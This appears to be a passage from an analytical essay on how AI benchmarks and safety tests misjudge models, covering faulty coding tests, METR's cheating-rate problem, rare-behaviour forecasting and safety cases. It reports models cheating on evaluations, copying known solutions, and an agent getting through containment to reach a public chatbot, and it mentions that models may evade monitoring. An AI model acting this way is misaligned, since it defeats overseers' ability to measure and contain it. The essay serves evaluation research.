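In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests cover three issues that the developers fixed together, but the description includes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

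The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, not far above the best score of 80.9%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass, because OpenAI chose problems that the model often failed.

Only the first category in the table clearly involves rejecting an unforeseen answer, and a different function name does not make a method novel. The same tests would accept a novel method if the code used the expected names. The audit is therefore strong evidence that scoring rules reject correct answers, but weak evidence that they reject novel methods.

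Some models passed the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. On problems like these, a model can score better by recalling the developers' solution than by working out its own.

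OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty. The share could be higher, because neither review covered tasks the filter had passed.

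The best models reached 80.3%, although an honest programmer could score only about 70% if all those faults made tests reject correct answers. This is partly because some faults make tests too easy. The engineers chose weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Some models also had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

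OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but it published examples that others can check, and the second audit also found faults that inflate scores.

### The airline booking

In the programming audits, tests often rejected correct answers because of small details. Claude Opus 4.5's answer to the τ²-bench airline task differed in substance from the expected one.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test in which the model acted as an airline's service agent. A distressed customer wanted to move his flights by two days, but he had a basic economy ticket, and the airline's policy did not allow flight changes on those tickets. The benchmark's designers therefore treated a refusal as the correct response.

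Opus 4.5 found another line in the policy: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It inferred that the customer could first upgrade to economy or business class and then change his flights, which the policy allows in those classes. This would cost him more, but each step followed the rules.

The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers had not anticipated the solution. A model that overlooked the line about cabins and refused would have passed, so a less careful reading of the policy could earn a better score on this task.

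Whether Opus 4.5 deserved credit depends on what the airline wanted. If the ban on changes exists so that people who want flexibility pay more, the upgrade serves that purpose. If the airline wants basic economy passengers to keep their original flights however much they would pay, the model found a loophole. The policy's text allows the solution but doesn't show why the ban exists, and nobody can ask the airline because it is fictional.

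Anthropic, which made the model, calls the solution legitimate and creative. But it says that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses "reward hacking" for unintended solutions that earn a high reward during training.

The solution combines two steps that the policy permits. It wasn't on the designers' list of correct answers, but travellers may well have described similar upgrades online, so the case doesn't show that the model went beyond its training data.

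### Three results for one model

Scoring rules can also give a model credit for an ability it did not use. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

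The estimated horizon depends enormously on how METR counts those runs.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The standard rule makes sense because a model that cheated did not do the work, and a user who needed the work would be no better off. But a model may cheat on a task that it could have completed honestly. Marking every such run as a failure then underestimates its ability.

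Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated avoids guessing what would have happened without the cheating. This works well if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and could not have solved. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is.

Counting cheating as success arguably gives a rough upper limit on a model's ability, since it resolves every doubtful case in the model's favor. But a model can pass a flawed test without being able to do the task, so the result may reflect the test's flaws more than the model's skill at long projects.

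The estimated time horizon depends on the rule for scoring cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we leave those attempts out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The simplest version of METR's formula sets the success rate equal to h/(h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the task length, so the horizon is 8.6, 20 or 47 hours, respectively.

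The real estimates differ by a factor of at least 23 depending on how cheating is counted, which far exceeds the usual statistical error. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, though they are wider for recent models, according to its January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026).

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. The middle one is highly uncertain because excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, as only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

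The lowest figure has the narrowest interval, but that interval covers only random error under the standard rule, not the possibility that the rule is wrong for this model. METR adds that its harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon with slightly different instructions.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but a conclusion based partly on the trend can't be independent evidence that the trend continued. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

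The problem has persisted since June. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR assessment from November, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Agents being tested in 2026 also acted on systems outside the test, and a score for the assigned task does not record such actions.

### Correcting an answer key

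The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath avoids some of these difficulties because each problem has a definite answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short program that computes its answer and gets one point if the result is correct and none otherwise. It can use any method, including one nobody has thought of. But if the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

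Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem in FrontierMath. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a later AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all before Epoch AI released a corrected version.

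The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 others, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, or 38% in total.

*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's collection of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This partly supports the defenders of benchmarks, because a test with many errors still put the models in roughly the right order. But anyone who used the earlier scores to judge how much research mathematics a model could do would have underestimated it.

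The correction also shows how much expert review can miss. The final share of faulty problems was about eight times what the second reviews had suggested, though the two figures may not have covered exactly the same kinds of error. AI assistance seems to have made a large difference, but a model that makes the same mistake as the answer key won't flag the error, and it will then get credit for its wrong answer when it takes the test.

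### What the remedies cost and miss

The easiest remedy is to accept more than one solution. τ²-bench could add the upgrade to its list of correct outcomes in an afternoon, but only because a model has already found it. The test would still mark the next unforeseen answer wrong.

A more general approach is to test what a program does and ignore how it was written. For example, the "get_annotation" task asks for a change to the diagrams that a tool draws, so testers could check the diagrams instead of looking for a function with a certain name. OpenAI wants tests that ignore unimportant details and resist shortcuts, but these aims can conflict. If looser tests reject 5% of correct answers instead of 15%, but accept 20% of incorrect answers instead of 5%, a model that actually solves 20% of the tasks will score 35%. The change would score the strongest models more fairly but make weak ones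 look much better than they are.

Experts completed about 5,100 individual reviews to select the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 faulty problems still got through. Reviewers who see a task before any model has tried it have to imagine the answers it might receive. Reviewers in the later audits had an advantage because they could focus on tasks that models had failed, and in the second audit they could also consult the models' attempts.

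Experts can instead grade each answer themselves. OpenAI does this with GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks on which trained reviewers judge the work as a whole. A reviewer can recognise a good answer that nobody had listed. But people have to repeat the grading for each new model, and they may disagree about an unusual answer or fail to understand it.

Reading logs works better against false successes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a typical evaluation produces about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Reading logs can also uncover good answers that a scoring rule rejected, as in open-world evaluations, but only if somebody reads the logs of failed runs too.

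This method misses anything that isn't flagged. METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection, so a low rate of observed cheating would not be entirely reassuring. Even when testers detect cheating, they may not know what the model would have achieved without it, as the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

Where it applies, formal checking is the best remedy for valid answers being rejected. Lean accepts a valid formal proof however strange its method is. Preparation takes the most work, because somebody has to translate both the problem and the proof, and Lean can't detect a mistranslated problem. Formal checking also can't settle the airline booking case unless somebody first decides whether the upgrade is a service or a loophole.

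No remedy is both easy and complete, so testers get the most from expert attention by directing it at surprising results. OpenAI found faulty tests by examining problems that a strong model kept failing, and it noticed that models had seen the answers when GPT-5.2 solved tasks that should have been almost impossible. This approach misses wrong scores that look plausible, such as when a mediocre model passes an easy task with an incomplete fix.

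## What a finite test can say about outputs it never saw

Even an error-free scoring rule can score only the outputs a model produced during the test. Testers may sample a few thousand outputs, while users may later generate millions. Testers can use statistical methods to draw conclusions about the outputs they did not sample, but only under assumptions about how people will use the model later.

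### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a model produces a certain dangerous output with probability p each time somebody uses it. By the repeated-sampling formula, the chance that n independent trials contain no such output is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

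p ≈ 3/n

If an output never appears in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without the output, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows up to 30,000 occurrences in ten million uses.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the probability | Occurrences this allows in ten million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
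| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

A model with a probability above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The true probability may be zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The last row shows why testing alone can't rule out very rare failures. To bring the bound down to one expected occurrence, testers need about three times as many trials as there will be uses.

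### Estimating how much a sample has missed

The rule of three concerns one behaviour that testers already have in mind. Good–Turing estimation concerns kinds of output that have not appeared yet. I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen kind is approximately

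(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If 1,000 observations include 50 kinds that each appeared once, the estimated chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is 5%. The estimate comes from removing one of the 1,000 at random and treating it as the next to arrive. It would be new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 50 of them.

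The 5% is a share of future observations, so we can't infer from it how many kinds remain unseen. There could be 50 that each turn up once in 1,000 observations, or 50,000 that each turn up once in a million.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used an extension of this method to estimate how many theorems language models can name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.

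| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 but has a higher estimated total, because it named more of its theorems only rarely. The totals are hard to accept as measures of knowledge, since they would mean that a small Llama model knows more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They probably reflect how much a model varies its answers when the same request is repeated. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised the estimates.

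The extrapolation is also long. If n₁ is the number of theorems seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on, the basic formula for the new theorems in t times as many further answers is

t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

With t = 100, one extra theorem seen three times changes the result by a million. Li and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version that shrinks these weights and ignores theorems seen more than a set number of times. Its estimates closely matched data they had held back to test it, but that test only reached t = 3. They justified t = 100 partly by noting that the estimates level off at around t = 80. But the smoothed formula levels off for any data, because each weight approaches a fixed limit as t grows, so the leveling off doesn't show that the models were running out of theorems.

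The method also could not have detected a novel theorem. If a model had stated a true but unpublished theorem, the check would have removed it as invalid because it was not in the databases. Li and colleagues say that counting proof techniques would be harder still, since a computer can't easily tell which techniques a proof uses.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from its probability

A test with no failures is still informative if testers know how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that a small test is likely to miss. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, testers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling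 the sentence.

Most of the risk usually comes from a few unusually effective queries, so the forecast concentrates on the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

The forecast score for the most effective of n queries is the score at which the share equals 1/n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. If the line is straight, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor, for example one half, each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

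| How rare the query is | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

Someone who tests 1,000 of these queries and reads one response to each will almost certainly see no failure. But the first two rows are enough to forecast the last row, where the model gives the dangerous response to one query about once in seven attempts.

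For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and the researchers measured how likely two Claude models and their base models were to respond with a fixed sentence containing harmful information. They then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000.

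Across all these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

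A model can give the same instructions in many ways, so a forecast about one fixed sentence covers only one of them. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and looked for a key term anywhere in the text. They forecast whether at least one query would elicit the information more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were right. In another experiment, they varied the prompt that set up the model as an assistant and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was five percentage points, though they warn that such questions may not reflect behaviour in open-ended use.

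The experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000, and a widely used model receives billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend further, but checking would require generating millions or billions of queries.

### When later use differs from the test

The rule of three, Good–Turing estimation and rare-behaviour forecasting all rely on later use resembling the sample. If it doesn't, a larger sample may not help. Suppose a model passes every test on ordinary requests. Later, 1% of its ten million uses are attacks of a kind the tests did not include, and 20% of these attacks, or 20,000, succeed. More tests on ordinary requests would not have revealed them. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it.

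Giving a model new tools can change the consequences of its outputs. A command to attack a server has no effect when the model writes it in a closed test. If a developer connects the model to the internet and lets it run commands, the same command starts the attack.

Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to fail. Suppose testers run 1,000 tasks of ten steps each and see no failure. They have observed 10,000 steps, so the upper bound is 0.03% per step. At that rate, a task of 1,000 steps would go wrong 26% of the time:

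1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1,000 ≈ 0.26

Even this assumes that later steps resemble the first ten, but a long task may lead to situations that never arise in a short one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

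Better elicitation has a similar effect, because it changes the probabilities estimated from the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled after OpenAI changed two settings. Any bound calculated under the old settings would have described a weaker system than the one people could use.

### Kinds of output that nobody is looking for

All three methods also require a rule for classifying outputs. To apply the rule of three, testers must recognise the behaviour when it occurs, and in rare-behaviour forecasting they must define it before they can measure its probability. They can therefore miss behaviour that their classification doesn't cover. For example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. Checking a million of that model's programs for security flaws would show very precisely how often it writes insecure code, but not that it recommended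 enslaving humanity in other answers.

Good–Turing estimation deals with unseen kinds of output, but it doesn't fully escape this problem because someone still has to decide what counts as a kind. If testers sort answers only into correct and incorrect, they will soon have seen both, and the method will predict no new kinds. With finer categories, it can predict that 5% of future outputs will be of new kinds, but it can't identify those kinds or show whether any of them matter.

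Keeping the outputs helps a little, but only once somebody has thought of a new kind of failure. Testers can then search the stored outputs for it and, if they find no examples, apply the rule of three.

### Using a model to look for surprises

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) try to widen the search by having a language model invent the tests. One model, the "scientist", is given some earlier tasks and proposes a new one, with code to run and score it. It discards proposals too similar to existing tasks. A second model, the "subject", attempts the rest, and the system records which ones it consistently solves or fails.

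The researchers first used GPT-4o in both roles. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter, at about ten cents each. Surprisingly, GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it left "Dog" in place.

The search was far from complete, since about 20% of proposals were still new at the end of the 5,000 rounds. Repeated runs found similar collections of tasks, so the results are reproducible, but this also suggests that one scientist misses the same tasks each time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, it found 2,873 tasks, many in areas that GPT-4o had not explored, such as the design of imaginary languages. So even if one scientist ran out of new proposals, the subject might still have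 abilities that another scientist would find.

Scoring is the other weakness. People judged 92% of GPT-4o's tasks to be clear and valid, and the automatic scores mostly matched theirs. Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where a surprising ability would matter most, and the automatic scores were slightly too generous. One of the printed successes looks doubtful. The task asks for a solid object that matches three views, but on a natural reading the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no solid can match both. GPT-4o described a pyramid three units high with a total height of five, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

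The experiments covered only single text exchanges, so they could not reveal failures that depend on tools or long tasks. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method alongside existing safety tests, not instead of them.

### Acting when tests cannot show absence

Since a model can have a dangerous ability that tests miss, a developer has to decide what to do before it knows. OpenAI faced this decision with its model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links a model's abilities to the safeguards it requires. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

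- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI based its conclusion on strong preliminary results and expert judgement, but had not shown that Astra could do this. It then acted as though Astra might have the ability. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

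Testing never completely rules out an ability, so the phrase "cannot rule out", taken literally, would require the same precautions for every model. In practice, somebody has to judge when a model's results are close enough to the threshold, and here the company that wanted to release the model made that judgement.

The precaution turned out to be justified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that, after further tests, the company believed Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, work on Astra could have continued for more than three weeks without the stricter controls. This one case doesn't show how often such warnings would be false.

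### Safety cases

Later in September, OpenAI proposed a more systematic approach, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries developed the practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies it to training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

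According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the argument must cover training that discourages harmful behaviour, containment in isolated systems, and live monitoring. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

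Containment matters most for outputs nobody foresaw because, like a firewall, it can block an attack on an outside server whatever the model writes. Several safeguards together can also support a stronger claim than any test could. If containment, monitoring and the model's own training each fail independently one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a single cause, such as the model finding a flaw in software they share, defeats all three one time in 1,000, that cause accounts for nearly all the risk. Testing each safeguard separately is not enough to show that they fail independently.

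Containment also has to work in practice. In the same month, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would vastly improve on current practice.

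### The case for precaution and its price

The main argument for precaution is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. A developer can end an unnecessary delay whenever it likes, but it can't undo an attack. If q is the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, H the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and D the cost of delay, precaution is worthwhile when

q × H > D

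If q is 10%, the harm only has to exceed ten times the loss from delay. The formula clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because nobody can measure q or H with much confidence.

The downsides of delay are easier to see. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy, while its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would limit Astra's release over hacking concerns. This hurts security as well as business, since OpenAI itself argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new requirements slowed releases but said they gave the company greater confidence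 to proceed safely.

A company that takes precautions alone may also fall behind others that don't. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed shared capability limits that a model could pass only after its company demonstrated adequate safeguards. It favoured basing these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

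A general measure like this could trigger precautions before anyone knows which dangerous output to look for. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
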